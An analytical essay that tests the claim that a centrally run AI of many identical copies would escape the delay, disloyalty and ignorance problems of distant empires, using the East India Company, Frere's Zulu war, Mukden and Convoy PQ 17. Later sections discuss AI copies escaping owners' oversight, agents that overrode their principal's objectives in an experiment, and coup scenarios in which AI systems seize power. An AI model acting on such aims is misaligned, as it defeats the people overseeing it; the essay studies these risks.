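# Whether a centrally run AI would escape the command problems of distant empires

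## Distance, delegation and what is meant by a centrally run AI

Early modern states and trading companies governed their overseas possessions by letter. Orders travelled only as fast as ships could carry them, and the officials who received them had their own careers, and often their own fortunes, to look after. Some writers on artificial intelligence argue that an AI made up of many copies of one model, joined by fast digital links, would avoid both problems, because its messages would arrive almost at once and its copies would share the same goals. Judging that argument requires some understanding of the several different problems that arose between capitals and their outposts.

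### A letter from Calcutta

In February 1764 the directors of the English East India Company in London banned their servants in Bengal from the inland trade in salt, betel-nut and tobacco. The servants (the Company's word for all its employees, up to the governing council) had pushed into this trade, refused to pay the duties that Indian merchants paid, and helped to start a war. The directors then softened the ban and told their officials in Bengal to devise a plan that was fair to the Nabob who ruled Bengal, to the Company and to its servants. On 30 September 1765 the Select Committee in Calcutta, the small group through which Robert Clive governed Bengal for the Company, sent the directors a plan for the salt trade. Clive proposed a trading society in which senior officials and officers held shares, with 35 per cent of the price going to the Company as a tax.

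The directors rejected the plan in a letter of 17 May 1766 and ordered Calcutta to leave the trade entirely to Indians. According to Malcolm's *The Life of Robert, Lord Clive* (1836), that letter arrived on 8 December 1766, 434 days after Calcutta had written.

By then the society that the directors had rejected was gone, as it had been set up for only one year. A second society had been trading since September under rules that raised the Company's share to 50 per cent and stopped Europeans from selling salt in the interior, because Clive had seen on his travels what trouble they caused there. The directors also didn't know that the army had nearly fallen apart that spring, when nearly two hundred captains and junior officers agreed to resign together over a cut in their allowances. Clive reached the mutinous garrison at Monghyr on 15 May. He was relying on his senior officers to restore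 order, and a letter from London dated 17 May would take away their salt income.

He delayed, declaring that the society would close on 1 September 1767. His successor, Harry Verelst, then gave it another year to collect its debts, and it stopped in September 1768, some 28 months after the directors had ordered its end. In December 1769 the directors changed their minds and opened the trade to everyone, Europeans included. Malcolm called all this "an inconvenience inseparable from distant legislation". That verdict is generous, since he worked from the Clive family's papers and defends Clive throughout, but the dates alone show how hard it was for the directors to control the trade from a distance.

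A time of 434 days was probably not unusually slow. Erikson and Bearman (2006), in *Malfeasance and the Foundations for Global Trade*, put the East six to eight months from London. One ship in their data, the *Prince Augustus*, left England on 25 November 1722 and reached Mocha on the Red Sea 190 days later, on 3 June 1723. The directors' salt letter arrived 205 days after it was dated. Later ships were faster. Qatar Digital Library's *London to Basra in Twenty-Two Days* gives 117 days as the average that contemporaries reported for the sea route from London to Bombay round the Cape. News could travel faster by other routes. In 1814 a report from London reached Basra, near the head of the Gulf, in 22 days, covering almost 6,000 kilometres by horse, coach and sail.

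These are one-way times, and a governor who asks a question has to wait for two passages and for the reply to be prepared. Of Calcutta's 434 days, the reply's journey out took 205. The other 229 covered the letter's voyage to London, the reading and arguing there, and the drafting, so better ships would have shortened only part of the wait.

What matters to the governor is how the wait compares with the pace of events around him. The round-trip time is the time from sending a report to receiving the order that answers it. Dividing it by the time in which events on the spot make such an order obsolete gives the delay ratio:

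delay ratio = round-trip time ÷ time until the order is obsolete

When the ratio is above one, orders tend to arrive too late. Clive's plan for the salt society ran for a single year, so its ratio is 434 ÷ 365, or about 1.2. Choosing the denominator takes some judgement, and it changes with the decision even when the route stays the same. Clive first heard of the officers' plot on 28 April 1766, and by 20 May he was at Bankipore giving officers their commissions back. The ratio for that crisis is 434 ÷ 22, or close to 20, so London could have had no say in it. The ratio was well below one for the standing order that the Company's servants pay the Nabob's legal duties, because nothing in Bengal made that order obsolete for years. Yet by Malcolm's account the servants ignored or evaded it however often London repeated it, which slow ships do not explain.

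### Three ways for an order to fail

An order from a distant centre can fail because of delay, disloyalty or ignorance. With delay, the order was sound when it was written but wrong by the time it arrived. With disloyalty, the person who receives the order understands it and has time to carry it out, but wants something else. With ignorance, the centre does not know the local facts, so the order would have been a bad one even if it had arrived the same afternoon. Ignorance is easy to confuse with delay, since old news also leaves the centre without the facts. Imagining an instant post helps to separate them, because it would fix stale information but would not supply facts that no one ever puts into a letter because they are too many, too local, or awkward for the writer.

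Delay played a part in the salt affair, because the second society was already running when the order to abolish the first arrived. By Malcolm's account, ignorance did too, since the directors had the new plan in front of them but judged it mainly by the crimes of the old trade, and Clive kept complaining for years that they lacked information.

Disloyalty is harder to identify. In 1767 Clive, back in England, wrote to Verelst that he trusted him to save the Company £300,000 a year, "however peremptory the orders of the Directors may be". He was urging a subordinate to disobey the Company for its own good. He may well have been sincere, and Malcolm reports that Clive's own accounts as governor closed with a loss. But Clive also reckoned a councillor's share in the society at £7,000 a year or more, when a councillor's salary was £350. From London it was almost impossible to tell whether a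 councillor was defending the society on its merits or to protect his income.

An agent can also have different aims from its principal without being greedy. *The Directors of the East India Company, 1754-1790* (Parker, 1977) describes a board of merchants and financiers who, until the mid-eighteenth century, resisted every attempt by their servants to acquire territory. In August 1765 Clive obtained for the Company the right to the revenues of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa, which he valued at £1,650,000 a year net. He was delighted and expected the directors to be too, although this was a different business from the one their predecessors had wanted to run.

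### How the companies managed their agents

Economists treat all this as a relation between a principal, the party that gives a task, and an agent, the party that carries it out with some freedom of action. The principal faces two problems. One is hidden action, meaning that the agent does things the principal cannot see, such as a captain who lingers in port and blames the monsoon. The other is hidden information, meaning that the agent knows things the principal does not, such as the actual price of pepper that week. In *Agency Problems in Early Chartered Companies*, Carlos and Nicholas (1990) use the related terms moral hazard, for slack or self-serving effort, and adverse selection, for the gap in knowledge between the two sides of a contract. They point out that this gap allows the self-serving behaviour. The captain could blame the monsoon because the directors knew less about the winds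 than he did.

Agency loss is what all this costs the principal. If V* is what the task would have been worth had the agent acted on the principal's wishes, V is what it was worth in fact, and C is the cost of watching and rewarding the agent, then

agency loss = V* − V + C

A company can lower V* − V by spending more on C (inspectors, audits, higher pay and gratuities). Past some point, further spending costs more than the theft it prevents, so a well-run company would still tolerate some disloyalty.

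Historians used to assume that chartered companies had no real control over managers abroad because letters were so slow. Carlos and Nicholas dispute this for the Hudson's Bay Company, which bought furs at posts on the shores of the Bay in what is now northern Canada. They argue that the company understood its agency problem and worked on it through employment contracts, control systems and a social structure that suited its aims. The man in charge of the New Severn post in 1690 earned £50 a year, and London shipped claret, hock and sherry for the managers' table. The company recruited men from Orkney, and the posts sent home accounts that listed the "overplus", the surplus a trader made by driving a harder bargain than the official rate of exchange. Some private dealing went on as well. *Covenant Servants*, an article on the company's contracts between 1670 and 1782, notes that a man could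 trap or trade for himself and split the proceeds with the company or with the captain of the supply ship. Sharing with the company gave him a reason to stay, but sharing with the captain could give a stake in the private dealing to someone the company might have wanted as a witness.

In *Managing the Manager* (1993), Carlos and Nicholas built a principal-agent model of the Hudson's Bay Company, calibrated it with the company's own records, and concluded that agency was a potential problem for chartered companies in general but that this one had its managers under control. But Erikson and Bearman cite the historians Jones and Ville, who find plenty of persistent opportunism in the histories of all these companies, including Hudson's Bay, and mostly unsuccessful attempts to stop it. The model also can't account for fraud that never reached the company's books. Still, the Royal African Company,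 which dealt in gold and enslaved people from West Africa and was chartered two years after the Hudson's Bay Company, had by Carlos and Nicholas's account a serious agency problem, because its agents were hard to monitor and could easily trade for themselves. Both companies governed by ship, so something other than the length of the voyage made the difference.

The East India Company's servants traded for the Company and used its resources to trade for themselves. In *Contract Enforcement in the English East India Company*, Hejeebu (2005) finds that this private trade, together with the threat of dismissal, made their contracts work. Salaries and the bonds that recruits posted before they sailed served little purpose.

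That is plausible because a servant considering fraud weighs the gain against the chance of discovery multiplied by what he would lose with his post, and distance makes discovery unlikely and late. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance is one in ten. A councillor who would lose only his £350 salary then faces an expected penalty of £35 for each year he would have stayed, which is less than the gain from almost any fraud. If the post also brings him £7,000 from trade that he can carry on only while he holds it, the expected penalty rises above £700. The two incomes are those of the salt society, an unusually rich case. Bonds worked no better than salaries. Edward Barlow, a first mate in 1682 and later a private trader, described the oath and the heavy bond that the Company required. On how well people had kept to them, he wrote "let their own consciences be the judge". Erikson and Bearman,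 who quote him, count both the oath and the bond as failures.

Erikson and Bearman go further than Hejeebu, because in their account the Company gained from conduct it was trying to suppress. In 1680 it withdrew from the "country trade", the port-to-port trade within Asia, and wanted its ships to load and come home. Its captains had an allowance of cargo space for private goods between Asian ports, and many stayed on to use it, buying in one port and selling in the next. No captain recorded this in his log, so the two sociologists inferred it from the voyages. They counted a voyage as private trade if the ship stayed in the East longer than the average for its season and returned to a port it had already visited. They excluded simple shuttles between two ports. Of 1,070 voyages between 1680 and 1764, 288 met the test. The captains' experience gives the method some support. About two thirds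 of the voyages whose captains already knew four or more of the regions concerned met the test, compared with about a quarter of those whose captains knew none.

They then mapped the network of ports connected by the Company's ships and removed the 288 voyages. The network split into two separate pieces in the periods beginning in 1712, 1720 and 1728. When they instead removed the same number of other voyages with matching destinations, the remaining network was always better connected, and a hundred random simulations for each period gave the same result. This is partly true by definition, since a ship that loops among many ports links more of them than one that sails straight home, but the directors had forbidden such looping. The captains of the 288 voyages were also about twice as likely as other captains to find new ports that later joined the network.

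The directors still had reasons to object. They hired their ships and paid penalties for late return, which may have taken up to 36 per cent of a season's profits. They kept trying to stop the practice and largely succeeded late in the eighteenth century. The Dutch company had controlled its people more tightly, through a single headquarters at Batavia, the modern Jakarta. Erikson and Bearman think this tighter control kept it out of new markets, above all direct trade with China, and eventually lost it its lead. In the formula's terms, the English captains' V may have exceeded V* in the long run. The captains knew things about Asian markets that London did not, and their disloyalty led them to act on that knowledge, which partly made up for the directors' ignorance. If the directors had cured only the disloyalty, the ships would have followed orders from people who lacked that knowledge.

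### Weights, copies and a centre

A present-day AI model consists of its weights, the numbers that its developers adjust during training and that determine how it responds to input. The weights are stored in a file, which anyone who has it can duplicate exactly. A copy is one running instance of the model. Exact copies have identical weights, which makes them more uniform than any company's clerks ever were. If someone trains a copy further, its weights change and it is no longer exact.

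The copies do not share context, which is the instructions, messages, memories and observations that one copy is working from. A copy that runs a warehouse and a copy that drafts contracts give different answers to the same question because they have different material in front of them. If they swapped contexts, they would swap answers too, apart from some randomness in how such models generate text. Exact copies differ only in what they know, at least when they start, whereas the posts of a trading company also differed in who their people were.

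The centre is the copy, or group of copies, that sets plans and gives orders to the rest. Any copy could fill this role if the others treated its messages as orders, so the centre needs no special weights. In economists' terms, the centre is the principal and each of the other copies is an agent. (In the AI industry, "agent" also means any model that uses tools and acts over many steps, whoever gives it the task.) The firm or people who own the system may in turn be the centre's principals, but the comparison with empires is about the relation between the centre and the other copies.

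"A single AI" can describe quite different systems. One is a program that runs at one site and makes every decision there, controlling remote cameras and motors. If the East India Company had worked this way, its directors would have steered every ship from London. Such a system delegates nothing, so it has no agents who could be disloyal, but its signals still take time to travel and it can still lack information about the place where its motors are.

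A centrally run AI is closer to the Company as it was. Copies work at many sites, each decides some matters for itself, and a centre has the last word. Delay returns whenever a copy must ask the centre before acting. Ignorance can return too, because each copy's context contains things that the centre's does not. The main dispute is whether disloyalty also returns among agents with identical weights.

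The copies could also operate without a centre. They would coordinate as equals, either by exchanging messages or by each relying on the others to reason as it does. This would remove the problem of late orders, but the copies would still need to act compatibly, and none would have the authority to overrule the rest if their actions conflicted.

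## The argument that one AI would not have an empire's command problems

Although a centrally run AI would be organised much like the East India Company, several writers have argued that it would be free of the Company's troubles, or of some of them. Most of them were thinking about firms, armies or digital minds in general, and each argued for only part of the case. Put together, it has six premises:

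1. Reports and orders travel between the centre and its copies almost instantly.
2. The centre can process all the reports in parallel, so none of them waits in a queue.
3. The agents are copies that share the centre's goals.
4. The copies keep those goals as they work.
5. The links stay open, and no outsider can read or forge the messages.
6. Whatever acts on the orders in the physical world carries them out as the centre intended.

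According to this argument, neither delay nor disloyalty would limit how far the AI could project power, that is, get its way at a distance by force, administration or trade.

Premises 1 and 2 deal with delay. Fast transmission would not be enough without premise 2, because a centre that received every report within a second but dealt with them one at a time would still keep its copies waiting. Premises 3 and 4 deal with disloyalty, at the start and later on. Premise 5 supports the others, since a cut link brings delay back and a forged order can make a loyal copy serve an enemy. Premise 6 deals with carrying out orders, since prompt and loyal copies may still depend on robots, lorries or hired workers that fail.

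The conclusion does not cover ignorance, so someone could accept all six premises and still expect the AI to give some bad orders because it lacked local facts.

The premises can also partly substitute for one another. If the links are fast and the centre can read every step each copy takes, it may catch a disloyal copy within minutes. And if the copies share the centre's goals, it can leave them alone for a while when a link fails.

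### Vanishing problems and shrinking problems

The strong form of the conclusion is that the command problems vanish. The delay ratio would be negligible for every decision, and the agency loss would be zero. For this to be true, all six premises would have to hold without exception. If each had a 90 per cent chance of doing so, and they were independent, the chance that all six held would be about 53 per cent.

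The weak form of the argument is that the problems shrink until they no longer protect a defender, meaning whoever the AI is trying to subdue, govern or outcompete. Some delay and waste could remain. Suppose a report and its answer took ten minutes in all. The delay ratio for the officers' plot of 1766 would then fall from close to 20 to about 0.0003. London could have directed the response from day to day, and the remaining delay would have been too short for any mutineer to exploit.

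The weak form still needs its own evidence. It depends on how quickly defenders can act, because they also have to pass reports up and orders down. It also assumes that command problems protected defenders, which was not always true. The Company acquired the revenues of Bengal despite its slow post.

### The case for the premises

In *What Fully Automated Firms Will Look Like*, Patel (2025), a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, applies this idea to a company. He imagines Google replacing all 30,000 of its middle managers with copies of an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The human Pichai knows his company through filtered reports, dashboards and key meetings. The central AI would absorb what every copy had seen, through written summaries, the models' internal numerical states, or direct changes to its own weights. Patel expects "approximately no miscommunication, ever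 again".

He also writes that there would be "no principal-agent problem" in which employees pursue something other than the firm's profit or lack the judgement to see what matters most. A copy of a good manager would have the manager's judgement wherever it worked, but it would still need local facts.

Patel labels the essay as casual speculation and is only 25 per cent sure that it roughly describes how such firms would work, even assuming AIs that can do basically anything a human can. He also wonders in a footnote whether the firm would want its copies to keep communicating in words or other discrete symbols, because having to compress a thought forces the sender to turn it into an insight. A firm that chose this would give up some of the perfect transmission he describes elsewhere in the essay.

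The physical basis for premise 1 is older. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares nerve fibres, which carry signals at up to 120 metres a second, with optical links, which carry them at the speed of light, 300 million metres a second. For any two parts of a system to exchange a signal and a reply within ten milliseconds, a brain must be smaller than 0.11 cubic metres, while an electronic system could be about the size of a dwarf planet. Bostrom was writing about the inside of one mind, but the same arithmetic applies to the distance between a centre and its copies.

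Premise 2 is about what the centre can take in. According to *machine learning futures 6* (2016), a short essay, people compute far more in their heads than they can ever tell anyone, because they communicate at only bits per second, while computers can pass on their results about as fast as they produce them. If that is right, a human headquarters is always working from a tiny sample of what its people know, and an AI centre need not be. (The essay itself is wary of Bostrom's idea of superintelligence. If people's emotional intelligence comes from this very bottleneck, machines without one might be unable to reproduce it.)

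Human organisations are also slower than their members. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's notes on Bostrom's book, gives the example of a shop chain whose employee can try to stop a thief on the spot, but only because the chain worked out how to deal with thieves months or years earlier. The centre of Patel's firm could work this out while the thief was still in the shop.

Bostrom describes a more modest arrangement, in which a billion copies of a program could synchronise their databases at intervals so that every copy knew whatever any of them had learned in the previous hour. The copies would need a common format for their memories, and information that goes out of date within an hour would still arrive too late. An hour would be quick enough for most decisions an empire or a firm makes.

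Bostrom argues that human groups waste much of their effort because it's nearly impossible to get everyone in a large group to share exactly the same purpose. He says a "copy clan", his term for a group of identical or almost identical programs with a common goal, would avoid such problems. But his definition assumes the common goal. A builder can be sure only that the programs are identical, and two identical programs that each aim to finish "my task" may still get in each other's way.

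Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, starts from the economist Mancur Olson's finding that large groups of selfish people struggle to obtain even things that would benefit all of them, because each member's share of the work hardly affects the result and each does better by leaving it to the others. Minds built without self-interest would not have this temptation. If they were also identical and had the same goal system, they could cooperate perfectly, with no losses from defection and no need for enforcement. In terms of agency loss, V* − V would include no loss from disloyalty, and C, the cost of watching and rewarding, would fall to zero.

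Sotala adds that perfect cooperation depends on digital minds being easy to understand and modify. The harder that is, the smaller the advantage. A builder who can't tell what goals a mind has can copy it exactly and still not know what the copies will pursue.

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, gives the version of the argument closest to an empire. It concerns brain emulations, hypothetical software that reproduces a human brain closely enough to do its work. A ruler could check one saved emulation for loyalty by examining copies of it with psychological tests, staged situations and direct observation of the software. Once satisfied, the ruler could copy it billions of times to staff "an ideologically uniform military, bureaucracy, and police force". Each copy would work for a short time before a fresh one replaced it, so its opinions would not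 have time to drift. There could be one such official for every other resident. Shulman thinks the same apparatus could uphold a liberal constitution or a permanent tyranny.

He also describes a war in which striking first destroys the enemy completely but retaliation kills 90 per cent of the attacker's inhabitants. Ordinary people would see that as a catastrophe, but a population of copies that care only about their common cause could regard it as routine, because new hardware would soon restore their numbers. Such soldiers would be very different from Clive's mutinous officers.

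The economist Robin Hanson was not persuaded. In *Shulman On Superorgs* he argues that people with perfectly matched values can still coordinate poorly, because much else affects whether they manage to act together. He also doubts that shared values are easy to maintain. He takes Shulman's intuition to be that a mind's values could sit in a small file, and that storing the same file in a thousand places would take no more resources than storing a thousand different ones. Hanson replies that in a large mind the values may not be separable from the rest. Parts that adapt to different local circumstances may also change their values, and finding and removing the differences could take a lot of resources.

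Constant replacement can also lose specialised skills, because what a copy learns in one job may be impossible to merge back into the common original. An organisation that keeps returning to a single version therefore ends up with workers who are decent at everything but worse at each job than a specialist would be. Hanson grants that copies of one highly trained worker would agree on values more easily and could coordinate "a bit better", so his objection counts mostly against the strong conclusion. Whether "a bit better" is enough to support the weak conclusion depends on how much the defender was relying on quarrels among the attackers.

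For premise 4, Bostrom offers a general reason to expect goals to last. An agent's present goals are more likely to be achieved if it still has them in the future, so it has a reason now to prevent changes to them. This applies only to final goals, because any sensible agent changes its intermediate ones as it learns. He also lists exceptions, such as an agent that adopts keeping promises as a final goal so that others will trust it. The larger problem is that an agent with a reason to keep a goal may be unable to, since a copy may not notice that its goals are changing. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* goes much further, arguing that institutions built from advanced AI could hold to a set of values for at least millions of years.

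The move from a firm to an empire depends largely on premises 5 and 6, which get much less argument than the others. Patel's Google trades in peacetime over networks that nobody is trying to cut, and most of its work consists of code, messages and negotiations. A power that rules unwilling people far away can't count on either condition.

### Command over the copies and command over the AI

This argument concerns the AI centre's command over its own copies. Human command over the AI is a separate relation. The principals are the owners, or a government that deploys the system, and the agent is the entire AI, including its centre. The owners could therefore lose control of the AI even if all six premises were true.

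Patel makes an exception for shareholders in a footnote to his claim that the principal-agent problem would end. He expects the problem between shareholders and AI managers to intensify, because the managers would suddenly know everything about the firm while the shareholders would still know "roughly nothing".

The copies' unity could make them even harder for the owners to oversee. A trading company's directors could hope that one servant would inform on another, but copies that all want the same thing have no motive to report each other to the owners, unless they also want to be honest with them.

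Economists have long studied agents who know more than their principals, but they disagree with some AI researchers about how far the results carry over. Hanson's *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* answers the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who had described a future in which AIs get better at hitting easily measured targets, some come to seek influence, and people gradually lose control. Hanson took this as a prediction of enormous agency rents. An agency rent is what an agent earns above the pay needed to hire it, because of what the principal can't see.

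Hanson argued that nothing in the economic literature supports such a prediction. Economists have found many things that make agents harder to manage, such as hidden actions, noisy results, agents who are hard to replace and agents who coordinate easily with one another, but greater intelligence is not among them. The models usually assume perfectly rational agents, and the rents in them are still modest. He asked the reader to imagine a twelve-year-old monarch choosing ministers, and doubted that the child would do worse with abler ones. He thought anyone who believes AI is radically different should have to show why.

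The models have limits that weaken this reply. Economists usually assume that the principal is as rational as the agent, so their results apply to clever agents but reveal little about cases where one side is much cleverer than the other. Most models also assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take, which excludes the unforeseen actions many AI researchers fear, and that courts will enforce the contract. Christiano's scenario also doesn't require enormous rents. A steward who skims a modest sum each year can eventually hire soldiers for a coup, but the models cover only the skimming.

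Still, Hanson is right to ask for an argument. Ordinary principals also fail to foresee what their agents might do, yet people keep hiring agents and mostly profit from it. Principal-agent models may also help show what would keep an AI's rents down. Competition among agents normally does this, and copying makes it easy to run many AIs against one another. But exact copies may compete poorly because they are so alike, which is also why, on this argument, they would be good subordinates.

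A comment under Hanson's post cites an early experiment, *Of Models and Tin-Men* (2023), in which Phelps and Ranson gave a simple online shopping task to agents built on the language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Both kinds of agent overrode their principal's objectives. The models are now old and the task was small, so the result is weak evidence of how large the problem is in current systems. But it does show that an agent can override its principal's objectives even when it earns no wages and the principal wrote its instructions.

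Both relations are involved when a human ruler tries to use AI agents in place of human ones. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) observe in *AI-Enabled Coups* that even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom might refuse an order. AI systems able to do all of that work, including robots that replace soldiers, could remove this check if their makers built them to be loyal to one person. They don't expect such loyalty by default, since they foresee pressure to make AI systems obey the law and ethical norms as well, but they worry that a leader may override those limits. In one of their scenarios, a government hurriedly buys military robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, with no clear rule for when the two conflict, and the robots obey some illegal orders.

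Here the centre is a human ruler, so premise 3 becomes the claim that the AI agents share that ruler's goals. Identical weights don't guarantee this, because if training has gone wrong without anyone noticing, every robot in the army may have the same hidden aim. Davidson and colleagues also consider this possibility, and think a coup using such systems might well succeed for a time, until the AIs took power for themselves.

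## Historical cases that separate delay, disloyalty and ignorance

The nineteenth century offers an approximate test of premise 1, the claim that reports and orders travel almost instantly. Within a lifetime, the time a message took between London and India fell from months to hours, while the officials at both ends still had their own careers and opinions. If delay had been the main cause of the command problems, the new telegraph cables should have ended most of them.

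### Six hours to Bombay

Headrick (2010), in *A Double-Edged Sword*, describes how long messages took between Britain and India. Until the 1830s sailing ships took four to six months each way, and a letter-writer could wait a year or two for an answer. In 1830 the steamer *Hugh Lindsay* went from Bombay to Suez in 31 days, and the letters it carried reached London 28 days after that. News of the Indian Rebellion of 1857 still took forty days. In a panic, the British government signed a contract for a cable, which broke on the rocky floor of the Red Sea before it carried any messages. A land line through the Ottoman Empire followed in 1865, but telegrams took more than six days on average, and the operators, few of whom knew English, often garbled them. In 1870 a British company laid a cable from Suez to Bombay, and the time from London fell to six hours. By the end of the century a message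 usually took one or two hours.

The directors' salt letter of 1766 took 205 days to reach Calcutta, roughly 800 times as long as a telegram to Bombay in 1870. The round-trip time can't have fallen by as much, since the telegraph didn't shorten the time that officials and boards took to decide. Lord Dalhousie, who governed India from 1848 to 1856, complained to the directors in 1852 about distance, but also about the number of officials, boards and references back and forth, which made public business slow even when everyone agreed.

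Contemporaries expected the telegraph to end the independence of officials abroad. Rathva writes in *Strategic Implementation of the Telegraph in India* that the British government believed the telegraph would allow much greater central control of overseas possessions. Lord Palmerston is supposed to have said, on receiving his first diplomatic telegram, "By God, this is the end of diplomacy!" (Spokojny 2023, *Review Essay 516*).

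Historians have found a smaller effect. Steury's (2004) review of David Nickles's *Under the Wire* reports that foreign ministries began to send more instructions and demand more reports, and that ambassadors who had been "laws unto themselves" lost much of their freedom. But Steury suspects that the loss was more annoying than real. Senior diplomats still had influence, and Nickles may have taken their complaints too seriously. According to the Publishers Weekly review, Nickles himself concludes that telegraphy did not always deprive diplomats of their autonomy.

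People did not always use a fast link when they had one. On 13 July 1914 the American vice-consul general in Budapest, under orders to save money, put his warnings of war in a letter. It reached Washington on 27 July, and Austria declared war on Serbia the next day.

Headrick, who also wrote a history of the cables, *The Invisible Weapon* (1991), focuses more on how the telegraph helped people under British rule. The network cost too much for the government to keep to itself, so it sold the service to the public. Indian nationalists used telegrams, newspapers and railways to organise across the subcontinent, whereas the rising of 1857 had stayed local. In 1908 a strike of telegraph workers spread by telegraph. This matters for the weak form of the argument because defenders get faster links too.

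### Frere's war

Southern Africa still had no telegraph cable to London in 1878. Telegrams between London and the Cape travelled partly by wire and partly by mail steamer, and could be transferred between the two at places such as Madeira. According to Hansard, the record of debates in Parliament, a telegram that Sir Bartle Frere, the British High Commissioner, sent on 5 November 1878 arrived on 23 November, and another, dated Cape Town, 8 July 1879, had reached the minister by 23 July. New Zealand, though much farther away, was already on the network. On 27 March 1879 a newspaper there, the Grey River Argus, printed a message sent from London three days earlier, reporting that a company had won the contract for the Cape cable.

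Frere wanted to break the power of the Zulu kingdom. O'Connor, in *Sir Bartle Frere and the Anglo-Zulu War of 1879*, argues that Frere expected a war with Russia, feared the Suez Canal would close, and thought the Cape route to India would not be safe while the Zulu king had 40,000 warriors on the border of a British colony. With Russian armies near Constantinople and war likely in Afghanistan, the Cabinet refused him troops on 12 October 1878. Sir Michael Hicks-Beach, the Colonial Secretary, then sent the troops anyway but told Frere not to attack. On 11 December Frere's representatives delivered an ultimatum that required the Zulus to disband their army. British forces invaded on 11 January 1879.

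That left 31 days in which an order could have stopped the war. At 18 days each way, a telegram and its answer would have taken 36 days, so the delay ratio was about 1.2. With a working cable, and two days allowed for the exchange, the ratio would have been below 0.1.

So delay played a part. O'Connor says that the order from London came too late, because Frere had already arranged the ultimatum. But he also says that Frere ignored repeated orders and could have stopped or postponed the war, and the dates support this. Hansard quotes a despatch that Frere wrote on 10 December, the day before the ultimatum. In it he repeated the government's "confident hope" of avoiding a war and replied that he could find little ground for it. So he knew what his principal wanted and disagreed. His despatch reached London on about 15 January, four days after the war began.

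Hicks-Beach had sent another despatch on 21 November. If it travelled as fast as Frere's, it arrived around 27 December, two weeks before the invasion. According to Hansard, a member of Parliament asked him on 16 December about a Reuters report that Frere had sent the Zulus an ultimatum. He answered that relations were threatening but, he hoped, not quite that bad. He may have had one more chance to intervene that day, because an order wired to Madeira might have reached the Cape by about 3 January if a mail ship was there to carry it.

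In November, Hicks-Beach told the Prime Minister, Disraeli, that he could not really control Frere without a telegraph and was not sure he could even with one.

Frere also argued from local knowledge, remarking in his despatch that he knew of no information the government had except what had passed through him. If that was true, the centre was ignorant, and its main source was the agent it was trying to restrain. But being on the spot did not make him right. He counted on a quick victory, and on 22 January the Zulus destroyed a British force at Isandhlwana.

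### Mukden, with the telegraph working

In 1931, by contrast, Tokyo was in telegraph contact with the Kwantung Army, which guarded a Japanese-owned railway in Manchuria, in north-eastern China. Two of the army's officers, Colonel Seishirō Itagaki and Lieutenant Colonel Kanji Ishiwara, wanted Japan to seize the region, and by the end of May they had a plan. The minister of war sent a major general to bring the army back under control. This persuaded the plotters to stage an incident themselves instead of waiting for the Chinese to respond to a provocation.

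At about 10.20 in the evening of 18 September a lieutenant set off explosives beside the track near Mukden, now Shenyang. The blast damaged a metre and a half of rail, and a train soon passed over the spot without difficulty. The army blamed Chinese saboteurs, shelled the Chinese garrison the next morning and held the city by that evening. Its commander, General Shigeru Honjō, was appalled that his officers had acted without his permission, until Ishiwara persuaded him to accept it. The cabinet in Tokyo decided to keep the fighting from spreading, but the army kept advancing and within five months had taken every major town in three provinces.

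The invasion lasted 162 days, so even if a telegram, a cabinet meeting and a reply had taken a full day, the delay ratio for the whole campaign would have been about 0.006. Tokyo could hardly have intervened on the opening night, because the shooting began within hours. But the government then had months to recall the officers, or to order the troops back to the railway and enforce that order.

The cause was disloyalty, though historians dispute how far the officers' aims differed from their government's. Sadako Ogata treats the invasion as the army's independent action, in defiance of orders from above. James Crowley holds that the officers and the civilian leaders had the same overall intentions, since both worried about Japan's lack of resources in a war with the Soviet Union or the United States. If Crowley is right, they disagreed mainly about method and timing. The plotters also had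 sympathisers in Tokyo. A fast link is of little use to a centre that can't agree on its orders. This affects the comparison with AI because the argument about copies rests on the assumption that the centre has one set of goals.

### Convoy PQ 17

The Convoy PQ 17 case of July 1942 involved no disobedience. The convoy had left Iceland on 27 June with 35 merchant ships carrying tanks, aircraft and other supplies to the Soviet Union. The main surface threat was the German battleship *Tirpitz*, which had moved to a harbour in the far north of Norway. In London, Admiral Sir Dudley Pound, the professional head of the Royal Navy, feared that *Tirpitz* was already at sea and close to the convoy. On the evening of 4 July he sent three signals in less than half an hour. They ordered the supporting cruisers to withdraw, then the convoy to disperse, and finally the convoy to scatter, so that each merchant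 ship would run for port alone.

The *Tirpitz* was still at anchor. She sailed the following day with two heavy cruisers and a group of smaller warships, and turned back that evening without having met the convoy. By then German aircraft and submarines were finding the merchant ships one by one. They sank 24 of the 35 over the whole voyage, nearly all after the order to scatter. The losses included 153 merchant seamen, 430 tanks, 210 aircraft and 3,350 vehicles, while Germany lost five aircraft.

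The signals arrived within minutes, so delay played no part. The cause was ignorance, although London was not simply less informed than the officers at sea. Neither could see into a Norwegian fjord, but London was reading some German naval signals and knew more about the *Tirpitz*. The officers at sea knew more about the state of the convoy. Its ships were together, its escort had fought off most of that day's air attacks, and no German surface ship was in sight. A commander who could see this and had no orders could have kept the ships together until an enemy appeared.

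The signals also left out the doubt behind the order. Captain Jack Broome, who commanded the close escort, and the other officers took the signals' growing urgency to mean that the *Tirpitz* was about to come over the horizon. Broome led his destroyers away to join the cruisers for the battle he expected, which left the merchant ships with even less protection. He could not easily question the order, because ships at sea transmitted sparingly to avoid giving away their position.

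Pound had reason to fear the *Tirpitz*. She came out, and if she had found 30 ships close together, she might have sunk more of them than the aircraft and submarines did. But he acted on a wrong guess about where she was that evening, which he could not have done with the communications of 1766.

### Cortés, and the four cases together

Hernán Cortés won even though his messages travelled slowly and he openly disobeyed his superiors. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) recounts his campaign for readers interested in AI. Cortés landed in Yucatán in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, on an expedition his superiors had not authorised. He entered Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, and took the emperor hostage. When the Spanish governor of Cuba sent a force twice the size of his to arrest him, Cortés left 200 men with the hostage, marched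 to the coast, defeated the newcomers and took the survivors into his army. He captured Tenochtitlan in 1521.

Cortés's disobedience lost the governor of Cuba everything he had hoped to get from Mexico, but it gained the king of Spain an empire, and in 1522 the king made Cortés its governor. Whether the disobedience harmed the principal therefore depends on whether the principal is the governor of Cuba or the king. For the king, V probably exceeded V*, and the same may have been true for the East India Company when its captains stayed on in Asia to trade.

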